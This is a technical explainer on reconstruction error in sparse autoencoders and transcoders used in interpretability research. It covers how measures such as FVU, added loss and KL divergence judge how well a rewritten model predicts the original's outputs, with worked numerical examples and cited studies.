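# Reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders and transcoders, and how far it limits predictions of a model's behavior

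## What a sparse dictionary is and what it leaves out

A sparse dictionary is a large set of learned directions that researchers use to rewrite a language model's internal activity. At each step, that activity consists of thousands of numbers that mean little individually. The dictionary expresses them as a weighted sum of a few directions, many of which correspond to something a person can recognize, such as Polish surnames. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains what a neural network computes in terms of its parts, use two main kinds of dictionary. Sparse autoencoders rewrite a state of the model, and transcoders rewrite a step of its computation. Neither is exact, so anyone using the rewritten version to predict the model's behavior needs to know how much the missing part matters.

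### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*). The running sum at a token's position is called the residual stream.

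A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, so that the vector for "it" can pick up content from the noun that "it" stands for. The MLP then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the layer's neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each token in its vocabulary that it comes next. To write text, a program uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it and runs the model again.

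Any intermediate vector in this process is an activation. Activations are hard to describe neuron by neuron because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. A method that returns at most one direction per dimension therefore finds too few directions to represent each feature separately. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give this reason in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* for making the dictionary much wider than the activation. The case against using neurons has weakened recently, however. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders and found that close to half of the active features in late layers match a single MLP neuron.

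### Rewriting an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers and passes it through a layer of $m$ units, where $m$ is far larger than $d$. In the notation of Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, slightly shortened, it computes

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

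The first equation, the encoder, compares the activation with $m$ directions to get one number for each. The activation function $\sigma$ then sets most of these numbers to zero. The second equation, the decoder, adds up the columns of $W_{dec}$, each weighted by its entry in $z$. A feature is one unit of this dictionary, with a direction (its column) and an activation strength (its entry in $z$). Shi and colleagues prefer the word "latent" because it leaves open whether the unit corresponds to anything the model uses. L0 is the average number of features active per token.

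Three activation functions are common. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. JumpReLU zeroes every number below a threshold learned for that feature and leaves the rest unchanged. TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers on each token, which fixes L0 at $k$.

Training leaves the language model as it is and adjusts only the dictionary, to minimize

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + S(z),$$

the squared error plus a sparsity term. In the older recipe $S$ is an L1 penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the activation strengths. JumpReLU dictionaries usually pay a price per active feature instead, and TopK needs no penalty at all. The L1 version has a side effect that a single feature is enough to show. Suppose that the right strength for a feature of unit length is $a$. Training then minimizes $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$, and the minimum lies at $z = a - \lambda/2$. The dictionary has found the correct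 direction and still reconstructs too little of it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, count this shrinkage among their reasons for using TopK.

Whatever the recipe, the reconstruction error is the true activation minus the reconstruction, $e = x - \hat{x}$, so that

$$x = \hat{x} + e.$$

This identity holds for every activation and every dictionary, good or bad, so a researcher who keeps $e$ can recover the original activation exactly.

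A small case makes the quantities concrete. Take a three-dimensional activation $x = (3, 2, 1)$ and a dictionary of five directions of unit length:

| Feature | Direction | Match with $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2 |
| 3 | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 1 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.2 |
| 5 | (−0.8, 0, 0.6) | −1.8 |

The match is the dot product of the direction with $x$. For simplicity, the encoder here has no biases and outputs the match directly. A TopK encoder with $k = 2$ keeps features 1 and 2 at strengths 3 and 2. The reconstruction is 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 1.2, 1.6), and the error is (0, 0.8, −0.6). The squared length of the error is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and that of $x$ is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, so the error accounts for 1/14 of it, or about 7%. The share rises to 5/14, about 36%, with one active feature and falls to zero with three, because features 1,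 2 and 3 span the whole space.

### Rewriting a computation

An SAE is trained to reconstruct the activation it receives. It describes what is present at one point in the model, but not how the model computes the next point from it. An SAE feature before an MLP connects to one after it through thousands of neurons, each with a nonlinearity, so the connection between the two features changes with the input.

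A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so the squared error in training becomes $\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert^2$. Since the transcoder can stand in for the MLP, the direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction with the later feature's encoder direction. This dot product depends only on the trained weights. Dunefsky and colleagues built their method of tracing circuits (the chains of features behind a particular behavior) on this product. But the weights are the transcoder's, and as Shi and colleagues point out, they describe the original model only to the extent that the transcoder approximates the MLP.

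It is not yet clear whether this convenience comes with a larger error than that of SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders did as well as SAEs or better on three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues report that in the first Gemma Scope release, a set of open dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, transcoders were strictly worse than SAEs of MLP outputs across six layers of the 2-billion-parameter model. Each group may have tuned its training better for one of the two methods, so the comparison does not yet favor either.

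The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) extends the idea over the depth of the model. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, write the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ as

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

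where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature strengths at layer $\ell'$. A single feature can thus cover something that separate transcoders would have to learn again at every layer. Training is expensive, since all layers have to fit at once. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, while the model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists CLTs for only the two smallest.

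For transcoders and CLTs, the identity becomes $y = \hat{y} + e$, where $y$ is the true MLP output. The error now includes any part of the MLP's computation that the sparse network does not reproduce, and each layer has its own error at each token. Circuit tracing represents these errors as separate "error nodes" in its graphs.

### Measures of the missing part

The standard summary of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

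$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over many tokens. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction. An FVU of 1 is no better than answering with the average activation every time. For a transcoder or CLT the same formula applies to the MLP output.

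The choice of denominator can change how large the error looks. In the example above, the error was 7% of the squared length of $x$. Suppose that activations at this layer average (3, 1, 0). The squared distance from $x$ to that average is only 2, so the same error of 1 is half of it. A large component shared by all tokens is easy to reconstruct and adds to the squared length, which makes the error look small. FVU avoids this by dividing by the squared distance from the average instead.

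Researchers call what sparse dictionaries fail to reconstruct "dark matter". Engels and colleagues define it as the unexplained variance in activations. Shi and colleagues warn that others have also used the term for two other quantities, the share of influence in a circuit graph that runs through error nodes and the share of prompts for which the graph gives no satisfying explanation. The three quantities have different denominators, so their percentages are not interchangeable.

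FVU concerns vectors inside the model. Behavior shows up in the next-token probabilities, and two other quantities measure changes there. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text. Lower is better, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. KL divergence compares two sets of next-token probabilities directly. If the original model gives token $i$ probability $p_i$ and the altered model gives it $q_i$, then

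$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

It is zero when the two agree on every token and positive otherwise.

If the original model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7 and "Lyon" 0.3, and the altered model gives each 0.5, the KL divergence is about 0.08 nats. If the text continues with "Paris", cross-entropy rises by 0.34 nats. If it continues with "Lyon", cross-entropy falls by 0.51 nats, so the altered model scores better on that token. These increases and decreases can cancel over a text, so average cross-entropy can change little even when the probabilities change on many tokens. KL divergence is above zero whenever the probabilities differ, whichever way they changed. Researchers measure both quantities by splicing, which means running the model with an activation replaced by its reconstruction, and they call the resulting rise in cross-entropy the added loss.

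### Why sparsity leaves an error

With $k$ active features, a reconstruction must lie in the $k$-dimensional subspace that those features span. A wide dictionary has an enormous number of these subspaces, one for each choice of $k$ features, but when $k$ is smaller than the activation dimension $d$, most points in the activation space lie in none of them. The error could be zero if the model's activations were exact sums of a few dictionary directions, but nothing guarantees that a trained model's activations have this form. Each additional active feature adds a dimension to the subspace, which allows a reconstruction closer to the activation. The encoder adds its own error because one matrix multiplication and a threshold will not always pick the best features or the best strengths.

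Gao and colleagues measured the trade-off on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of the time. They trained TopK dictionaries on activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model and fitted the error, divided by that of always predicting the average, with a formula in the number of features $n$ and the number active $k$:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}.$$

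For a dictionary of 16 million features, the formula gives an error of about 0.30 at $k = 32$ and 0.23 at $k = 128$. The second term, which does not contain $n$, is the error that would remain with an unlimited number of features. It falls only from 0.20 to 0.18 between the same two values of $k$. Gao and colleagues limit the fit to small $k$, since reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the dimension of the activation. The estimate of this remaining error is also an extrapolation beyond any dictionary they trained.

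Errors of this size remain normal. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open 36-layer model. Their best version left 27% of the variance unexplained with 360 features active per token, or 10 per layer on average. When every layer had exactly 10 active features, FVU ranged from 5–12% in the first few layers to over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting the CLT shift features toward the layers with high error lowered FVU there by less than 2 percentage points. More active features reduce the error only among CLTs trained with the same method. A JumpReLU version with 452 active features per token had a higher FVU, 32%, and 41% of its dictionary had stopped firing.

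A researcher could remove the error, but the dictionary would no longer be useful. With as many active features as dimensions, almost any set of directions can reconstruct the activations exactly, whether or not the directions mean anything. An extremely wide dictionary can also remove the error without explaining the activations. If we add the direction of (3, 2, 1) to the small dictionary above, one active feature reconstructs the activation perfectly, but that feature only records a single vector. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with $k = 1$ would do this for every activation. A low FVU at a low L0 therefore doesn't prove that a dictionary is good, and any dictionary sparse enough to read will leave some error.

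That error matters in practice when the rewritten version is used in place of the original. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest CLT, and the result agreed with the original on the most likely next token for half of their test prompts. They had kept only prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, which removes the easy cases, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Neither this rate nor an FVU measures how far off a prediction for a new prompt may be. It remains to ask how precisely one can predict the original model from its rewritten version, and whether the loss that the error causes sets a bound on that precision.

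## Measuring what the error costs the model's output

The effect of a reconstruction error on a model's behavior depends on how the later layers process it, so two errors of the same length can have very different effects. Researchers therefore measure the effect at the model's output, using a method called splicing. They run the original model on a text and record its next-token probabilities at every position. Then they run it on the same text again, but at one layer they replace each activation $x$ with the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and they compare the new probabilities with the recorded ones. To test a transcoder, they replace the MLP's output with the transcoder's output instead.

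The replacement usually covers every position in the text, so attention in later layers also uses reconstructed activations from earlier tokens. A change in one prediction can therefore come from errors at many positions. Adding the error $e$ back to the reconstruction is a simple way to check the code, because the output must then match the original model's, apart from rounding.

### Four ways to compare the outputs

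To write the added loss as a formula, let $p_t$ be the probability that the original gave to the token that actually came next at position $t$, and $q_t$ the probability that the spliced model gave it. Over $N$ positions,

$$\Delta L = L_{spliced} - L_{orig} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \ln \frac{p_t}{q_t}.$$

To get the added loss, researchers subtract the original model's cross-entropy, which would remain even if the reconstruction were perfect. Loss recovered puts the added loss on a percentage scale, where 100% means none was added. Researchers average KL divergence over all positions. Top-1 agreement is the share of positions where both models have the same most probable token.

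| Measure | Needs the true next token? | Suited to asking |
|---|---|---|
| Added loss | Yes | How much worse does the spliced model predict text? |
| Loss recovered | Yes | How does the reconstruction compare with deleting the activation? |
| KL divergence | No | How far have the original's probabilities moved? |
| Top-1 agreement | No | How often would the most likely next token stay the same? |

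KL divergence and top-1 agreement are the most useful measures for forecasting the original model, because both compare the spliced model's output with the original's, but they can disagree. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the spliced model gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the top token changes although the KL divergence is below 0.001 nats. If the probabilities go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.51 and 0.49, the top token stays the same although the KL divergence is 0.35 nats. In the second case, a program that always picks the most probable token would produce the same next token as before, but one that samples from the probabilities would pick the less likely token almost five times as often.

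### Loss recovered depends on a very low baseline

To compute loss recovered, researchers also measure the loss $L_{abl}$ after ablation, which usually means setting the activation to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{spliced} - L_{orig}}{L_{abl} - L_{orig}}.$$

Loss recovered can be high even when the spliced model predicts much less accurately than the original. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2 nats, the spliced model 3 and the ablated model 13. Loss recovered is then 1 − 1/11, or 91%. The geometric mean probability of the correct token is 13.5% at a loss of 2 nats and 5% at 3 nats, so the spliced model gives the correct token, on average, little more than a third of the probability that the original did.

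The percentage is high because almost any reconstruction does better than the ablated model. Setting the residual stream to zero halfway through a model deletes everything the earlier layers have computed. The ablated model in this example does worse than guessing uniformly among 100,000 tokens, which would give a loss of 11.5 nats.

In recent results too, a large difference in added loss can appear as a small difference in loss recovered. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate TopK dictionary at each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. Added loss was more than five times as high at the last layer (0.389 nats) as at the best layer (0.070 nats), but loss recovered was only slightly lower, at 94.5% compared with 98.9%.

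The baseline also depends on where the researcher splices in the reconstruction. Removing one MLP often raises a model's loss only slightly, because the residual stream carries the rest of the information past it. If zeroing an MLP adds 0.05 nats to the loss, a transcoder that adds 0.005 nats recovers 90% of the loss. That is about the same score as in the example above, but the added loss is 200 times smaller. A loss-recovered figure is therefore hard to interpret without the original and ablated losses.

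### Expressing the loss as training compute

In 2024 Gao and colleagues proposed a different scale, based on the compute used in pretraining, the main phase in which a language model learns to predict text. A model's loss falls fairly predictably as pretraining compute increases, so one can look up how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach the spliced model's loss, and divide that by the compute used to train the original.

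OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* reports that when a dictionary of 16 million features was spliced into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with roughly 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Loss recovered for the same dictionary was 98.2%.

The two figures are compatible because even a large increase in compute lowers a large language model's loss only slightly. Suppose that, near the original model's training compute, each tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.2 nats. A spliced model with an added loss of 0.1 nats then matches a model trained on about a third of the compute, and one with an added loss of 0.2 nats matches a model trained on a tenth. If ablation raises the loss by 10 nats, an added loss of 0.2 nats still counts as 98% recovered.

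This scale makes small increases in loss easier to judge, but it requires a curve of loss against compute for models of the same kind. Developers that train a series of models have this curve, but outside researchers usually have to estimate it. The scale also compares only average loss. A spliced GPT-4 with the same loss as a smaller model may not make the same mistakes, so the 10% figure is not the share of GPT-4's behavior that the dictionary preserves. The figure comes from one dictionary at one layer, tested on passages of 64 tokens.

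### Why added loss is not KL divergence

Compute-equivalent loss inherits a more basic limitation from added loss, which is that it scores the spliced model against the text. The original model's probabilities enter only through the tokens that happened to come next. Suppose that in some context the original gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, and the spliced model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The KL divergence is

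$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} = 0.22 \text{ nats},$$

whatever the text contains. The added loss depends on how often the first token actually follows:

| First token follows | Added loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.22 nats | 0.22 nats |
| 66% of the time | 0.00 nats | 0.22 nats |
| 80% of the time | −0.19 nats | 0.22 nats |

In the middle row, the spliced model predicts the text exactly as well as the original, although it has moved 30 percentage points of probability from one token to the other. In the last row, it predicts the text better than the original.

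Added loss and KL divergence average the same log ratios with different weights. If token $i$ follows a context with true frequency $r_i$, the expected added loss in that context is $\sum_i r_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, which uses the text's frequencies as weights. The KL divergence is $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, which uses the original model's probabilities. When those probabilities match the true frequencies, the two quantities are equal, and since KL divergence is never negative, added loss can't be either. Added loss is lower than KL divergence, and can be negative, when the spliced model happens to correct some of the original's mistakes about the text.

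When the spliced model corrects a mistake that the original model makes, it gives a wrong prediction of the original's behavior. The correction also lowers the average added loss, so that measure can understate how far the spliced model has departed from the original. KL divergence does not understate the departure, and it can also be used to bound how far a probability has moved.

### A reconstruction that predicts better than the original

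Zeng and colleagues' ScopeSAE provides a real case of negative added loss. Most SAEs work at a fixed layer, but ScopeSAE chooses one for each token, from layers 3 to 11 of the same small Llama model. For each layer, it computes the gradient of the next token's log-probability with respect to the activation, which gives the direction in which a small change would raise that probability fastest. The dot product of this gradient with the activation estimates how much the layer's state contributes to the prediction. ScopeSAE standardizes these scores across layers, selects the layer with the highest score, reconstructs the activation there with 64 active features, and writes the result back to that layer only.

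These reconstructions lowered the model's cross-entropy on web text by 0.20 nats, which put loss recovered at 103%. Zeng and colleagues call the effect "reconstruction-better-than-original" and report that, to their knowledge, nobody had found it in SAEs before.

The procedure uses the true next token to choose the layer, which could leak the correct answer. Zeng and colleagues tested this by choosing the layer from the model's own most probable token instead and retraining the dictionary on the newly selected activations. The loss still fell, by 0.21 nats, so this leakage does not explain the result.

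However, the KL divergence does not indicate that the reconstruction is better. Zeng and colleagues do not state its unit, but their fine-tuning code sums it over tokens and divides by the number of texts, each 512 tokens long. If they computed the reported values this way, dividing by 512 gives the approximate nats per token in the last column.

| Dictionary, 64 active features | Added loss (nats) | KL divergence as reported | KL per token (inferred) |
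|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeSAE | −0.20 | 495 | 0.97 |
| TopK at layer 11 | +0.10 | 109 | 0.21 |
| RouteSAE | +0.11 | 83 | 0.16 |
| ScopeSAE after KL fine-tuning | +0.07 | 98 | 0.19 |

Like ScopeSAE, the earlier method RouteSAE chooses a layer for each token, but it learns the choice by minimizing reconstruction error. Whatever the unit, the KL divergence from the original model's output is about four and a half times as large for ScopeSAE as for the ordinary TopK dictionary. Among the three methods without fine-tuning, ScopeSAE ranks first by added loss and last by KL divergence.

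For the last row of the table, Zeng and colleagues froze the encoder and trained the decoder further, with an extra penalty on KL divergence. This brought the output closer to the original model's, but the improvement in loss disappeared. They read this as evidence that the improvement depends on decoder directions that only their choice of layers can produce. The fine-tuned version is clearly better for forecasting, since its KL divergence is a fifth as large.

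The loss fell by 0.44 nats on tokens where the original model's most probable token was correct, and rose by 0.14 where it was wrong. Together with the overall average, these figures imply that the original's first choice was correct on about 59% of tokens. The breakdown indicates that the spliced model puts more probability on what the original already favored. This lowers the average loss if the original was less confident on this text than its accuracy justified, as in the last row of the two-token example.

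Zeng and colleagues give a similar account and conclude that the high KL divergence reflects sharper predictions, with probability shifting toward the correct next token, instead of a damaged reconstruction. But on the other 41% of tokens, the correct token lost probability on average. Sharper predictions also differ from the original model's, so someone who used the spliced model to forecast how often the original outputs its most likely token would overestimate the frequency.

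The effect also appeared in three other models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. It was largest in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, where the loss fell by 1.15 nats and the reported KL divergence was 851, the highest of the four. All four models are instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further to answer users, but the test text was ordinary web pages. Instruction tuning can shift a model's probabilities away from the frequencies of web text, which would leave errors that a reconstruction could correct. Testing base models, which have not been instruction-tuned, would show how much of the effect comes from this mismatch.

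### Replacing one layer and replacing all of them

All the results so far come from splicing in one reconstruction per token and leaving the rest of the model intact, so later layers can still compute correct results from the information that survives. Explaining a whole computation in terms of features requires replacing every MLP with a transcoder, which is a sparse substitute. This produces a replacement model, in which nothing corrects the transcoders' errors.

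Errors at different layers interact. The first transcoder's error changes the input to the next attention layer and the next transcoder. That transcoder learned from the original model's activations, so its own error may grow when it receives activations that the original would not have produced. Small failures can also add up quickly. As a rough calculation, if each of 17 replacements left the top token unchanged 96% of the time, and the failures were independent and never canceled, the top token would stay the same through all 17 only about half of the time.

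Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) to replace the MLPs in an 18-layer research model. Their largest CLT, with 10 million features, had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5% with 88 features active per token. With this CLT in place of the MLPs, the model's top token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. Larger CLTs matched more often than smaller ones, and CLTs matched more often than separate transcoders at each layer. The test did not freeze attention patterns, so these could also differ from the original's.

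Their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, had 30 million features and left an error of 21.7% with 235 features active per token. This error is almost twice as large as in the 18-layer model, although nearly three times as many features are active. The 50% match rate was measured on the 18-layer model, and there is no simple way to convert the larger error into a match rate for Haiku.

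### How the choice of prompts changes the agreement

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, a study of how Qwen-3 models handle a store of facts about a user. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the replacement model's top token matched the original's on 98.7% of prompts for the models with 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and on 97.3% for those with 4 and 8 billion. The study used 50 prompts for each of three tasks, so these percentages correspond to two and four mismatches out of 150.

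Better dictionaries probably don't explain the whole gap, because Ameisen and colleagues found that separate transcoders do worse than CLTs. The prompts differ far more than the dictionaries do. Ameisen and colleagues sampled prompts at random from a broad collection of text and excluded those on which the original model was confident. One remaining prompt ends with "the optical fiber 104 is optically", and the next word is "coupled". The original model was correct on every prompt, so the match rate is also the replacement model's accuracy on this set.

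Mao and colleagues tested a single position in each prompt, just after a fixed opening in JSON, a structured data format. In one task, the model must name one of four operations: add, update, delete or none. In another, it continues a fact that begins with the word "User", where the next word is usually a verb. The format rules out most of the vocabulary, so the original model can often assign a high probability to one next word.

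Confidence matters because a replacement changes the top token only when it closes the gap between the two leading candidates. If the gap is measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, it is 0.5 nats for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and 4.6 nats for 0.98 and 0.01. An error that shifts the gap by 1 nat toward the second candidate changes the top token in the first case but not in the second. The same replacement model could therefore agree with the original on half of the uncertain tokens and 99% of the confident ones. Its measured agreement would be 50% on a test set of uncertain tokens, 99% on a test set of confident ones, and about 75% on an even mixture.

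The rate for ordinary text is not simply an average of the two published figures, because ordinary text includes both kinds of token that Ameisen and colleagues filtered out: easy tokens and tokens that the original model gets wrong. Agreement may be lower on the second kind. A forecaster needs the rate on prompts like those in the forecast, and the rate a trivial rule would reach. If the correct operation were "none" in 90% of cases, a rule that always predicted "none" would agree with an accurate model about 90% of the time.

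A second possible reason for the gap is that Mao and colleagues kept each layer's error in the replacement model during the agreement test. They add these errors back when tracing circuits, but they do not specify whether they left them out of the test. The average KL divergence in the test was between 0.0004 and 0.0026 nats, with the MLPs of all 28 to 40 layers replaced. By comparison, the single TopK reconstruction in the small Llama model degraded the output by about 0.2 nats per token, if the inferred unit is right. Confident predictions could explain part of this difference. Retained errors could too, in which case rounding in the 16-bit arithmetic would have produced the few mismatches.

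Mao and colleagues found no sign that the 0.6-billion-parameter model has the circuits larger models use to extract facts, and they cite the 98.7% agreement to rule out a poor transcoder as the reason. The figure supports this only if the test left out the reconstruction errors. If the errors were added back, even a transcoder that output only zeros would agree with the original model almost every time.

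## Why the size of the error does not tell the damage

FVU takes less compute to measure than KL divergence, because it needs only the activations at one layer and doesn't require running the later layers. But FVU alone does not predict how far the model's output moves, because that depends on the direction of the error as well as its length.

### Two errors of the same length

Let $f(x)$ be one number that the later layers compute from the activation, such as the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two candidate tokens. Splicing replaces $x$ with $\hat{x} = x - e$. For a small error, a Taylor expansion around the true activation gives

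$$f(\hat{x}) - f(x) = -\,g \cdot e + \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{\top} H e + \dots$$

The gradient $g$ lists how fast $f$ changes with each coordinate of the activation. The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives, so the second term accounts for the curvature of $f$.

If a two-dimensional activation has $g = (2, 0.1)$ and we ignore curvature, an error of (0.1, 0) changes $f$ by 0.2 and an error of (0, 0.1) changes it by 0.01. Both errors have length 0.1, so they count equally in FVU and in the training objective. Their effects on KL divergence differ even more, because for small changes KL grows with the square of the change in $f$. If the two tokens start at a probability of 0.5 each, the first error produces a KL divergence of about 0.005 nats and the second about 0.0000125 nats, which is 400 times smaller.

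The error's length limits the first term, since $|g \cdot e| \le \lVert g \rVert \, \lVert e \rVert$, but an error reaches that limit only if it is parallel to the gradient. In a space of $d$ dimensions, an error in a random direction typically produces a change of $\lVert g \rVert \, \lVert e \rVert / \sqrt{d}$, which for $d$ = 2,500 is a fiftieth of the limit. In a real model, the worst error of a given length therefore has a much larger first-order effect than a typical one.

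Curvature can make an error have a large effect even when its gradient term is small. If the second derivative along the second coordinate is 30, the error (0, 0.1) gains a term of ½ × 30 × 0.01 = 0.15, and its total effect is 0.14 instead of 0.01. Doubling the length of an error doubles the gradient term and quadruples the curvature term. Both $g$ and $H$ differ from token to token, so no single factor converts lengths into output changes.

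A Taylor expansion may fail altogether to predict the effect of larger errors. *Activation Plateaus* reports that when a researcher moves an activation step by step from its value on one input to its value on another, the downstream computation can stay almost unchanged for most of the way and then switch suddenly. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) reports that these flat regions appear to be much larger than the linear pieces into which an MLP divides its input space. The gradient is close to zero in the middle of a flat region, so the expansion predicts almost no change, even for an error large enough to leave the region.

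### Reconstruction errors compared with random noise

Comparing a dictionary's error with a random error of the same length directly tests whether length alone determines the damage. Wes Gurnee did this in March 2024 for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with a 768-dimensional residual stream. He replaced the residual stream at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, then with a random point at the same distance from the true activation, and measured the effect of each on 2 million tokens. The reconstruction raised KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point, depending on the layer, and the increase in loss showed a similar gap. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) recounts that the result puzzled researchers, who came to describe SAE errors as pathological.

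Gurnee found that neither the shrinkage caused by L1 training nor the accumulation of related errors over many tokens accounted for the gap. When he replaced the activation at a single token, KL divergence at that token was still more than twice as high as for random noise. The damage also varied widely from token to token. He compared the reconstructions of individual tokens with 500 random points each, and many did about as much damage as the typical random point, while many others did far more. On attention outputs, where a replacement leaves the rest of the residual stream intact, KL divergence was only 0.9 to 1.7 times that for random noise.

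The comparison depends on how the random points are chosen. Gurnee's were equally likely to lie in any direction, but a model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) expected real activations to sit on plateaus, where small perturbations have little effect, and a push toward a feature's direction to have a large effect. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) supports this distinction, with further evidence that GPT-2 responds more to a push toward another real activation than to a push in a random direction.

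Uniform noise is unusually harmless if later layers read the same directions in which activations vary. As an invented example, suppose the output of GPT-2 small depended equally on 100 of its 768 dimensions and not at all on the rest. Uniform noise would have 13% of its squared length in those 100 dimensions. An error of the same total length with half of its squared length there would cause almost four times the KL divergence. A gap like Gurnee's can therefore arise without any special fault in the SAE.

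Lee and Heimersheim tested this possibility with a different random baseline, which they call "cov-random mixture". Judging by the name, it uses noise shaped by the covariance of the activations. It does not use the particular activation being tested. They found that the KL divergence from SAE errors was no longer pathologically high compared with this baseline.

The two baselines answer different questions:

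| Random baseline | Question it answers | Result on GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| All directions equally likely | Can one predict the damage from the length alone? | No, the damage was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high |
| "Cov-random mixture" | Is the SAE's error worse than more realistic noise of the same length? | Not to a degree that looks pathological |

Lee and Heimersheim's result shows that SAEs do not have a peculiar defect, but their errors still do just as much damage. Someone who simulated the missing part with uniform noise of the right length would still predict too small a change in the output. The better baseline also uses the way the errors are spread over directions, which FVU does not measure.

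The effects of features vary in a similar way. Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along feature directions and found that the effect on the output was larger or smaller than their baseline, depending on the type of SAE and its L0. Features from SAEs with a lower L0 had more influence. End-to-end SAEs are trained for their effect on the output, but their features had no more influence than those from ordinary SAEs.

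*Evaluating Synthetic Activations* built artificial activations by summing SAE features, matching statistical and geometric properties of real activations. The artificial ones lacked the plateaus that surround real activations, where small changes barely affect the model's output. Although the encoder chooses features to fit a particular activation, an SAE reconstruction is also a sum of features, so it may be more sensitive to small changes than the original activation, which FVU would not measure.

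### A larger error with a smaller KL divergence

The experiments on GPT-2 compare errors of equal length. Shabalin and Piotrowski provide a stronger case by comparing transcoders with the MLP's own neurons on current open models. They found that the method with the larger reconstruction error matched the original model's output more closely.

In these models the MLP computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{down}\big(\sigma(W_{gate}\,x) \odot W_{up}\,x\big),$$

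where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number. A neuron's value is thus the product of two quantities and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Since the two signs respond to different input directions, Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two features. To make the layer sparse, they keep the $k$ values of largest magnitude on each token, with $k$ between 32 and 128, and set the others to zero.

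This does badly at first. On Gemma 3 4B, the thresholded neurons had a high KL divergence and an FVU above 1, so they reconstructed the MLP output worse than a constant would. The probable reason for so high an FVU is a normalization step that Gemma 3 applies after the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski then added a trained linear correction,

$$\hat{y} = W_{recon}\, y + b,$$

where $y$ here stands for the output of the thresholded MLP. The correction starts as the identity and learns from web text to reduce both FVU and the KL divergence from the original model. It leaves the selection of neurons unchanged and alters only what each of them writes to the output.

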